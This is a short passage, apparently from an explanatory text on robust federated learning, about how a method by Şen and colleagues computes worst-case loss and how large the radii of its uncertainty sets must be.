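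Ten training runs took about two hours on one graphics processor. The search for the worst clients was approximate, so the computed worst-case loss may be too low. The sets also may not overlap, and the approximation can still return a finite number if they don't. Şen and colleagues therefore recommend choosing radii large enough that some known distribution lies in every set. No radius is large enough for chi-square or Kullback-Leibler balls around two samples with no patient in common.
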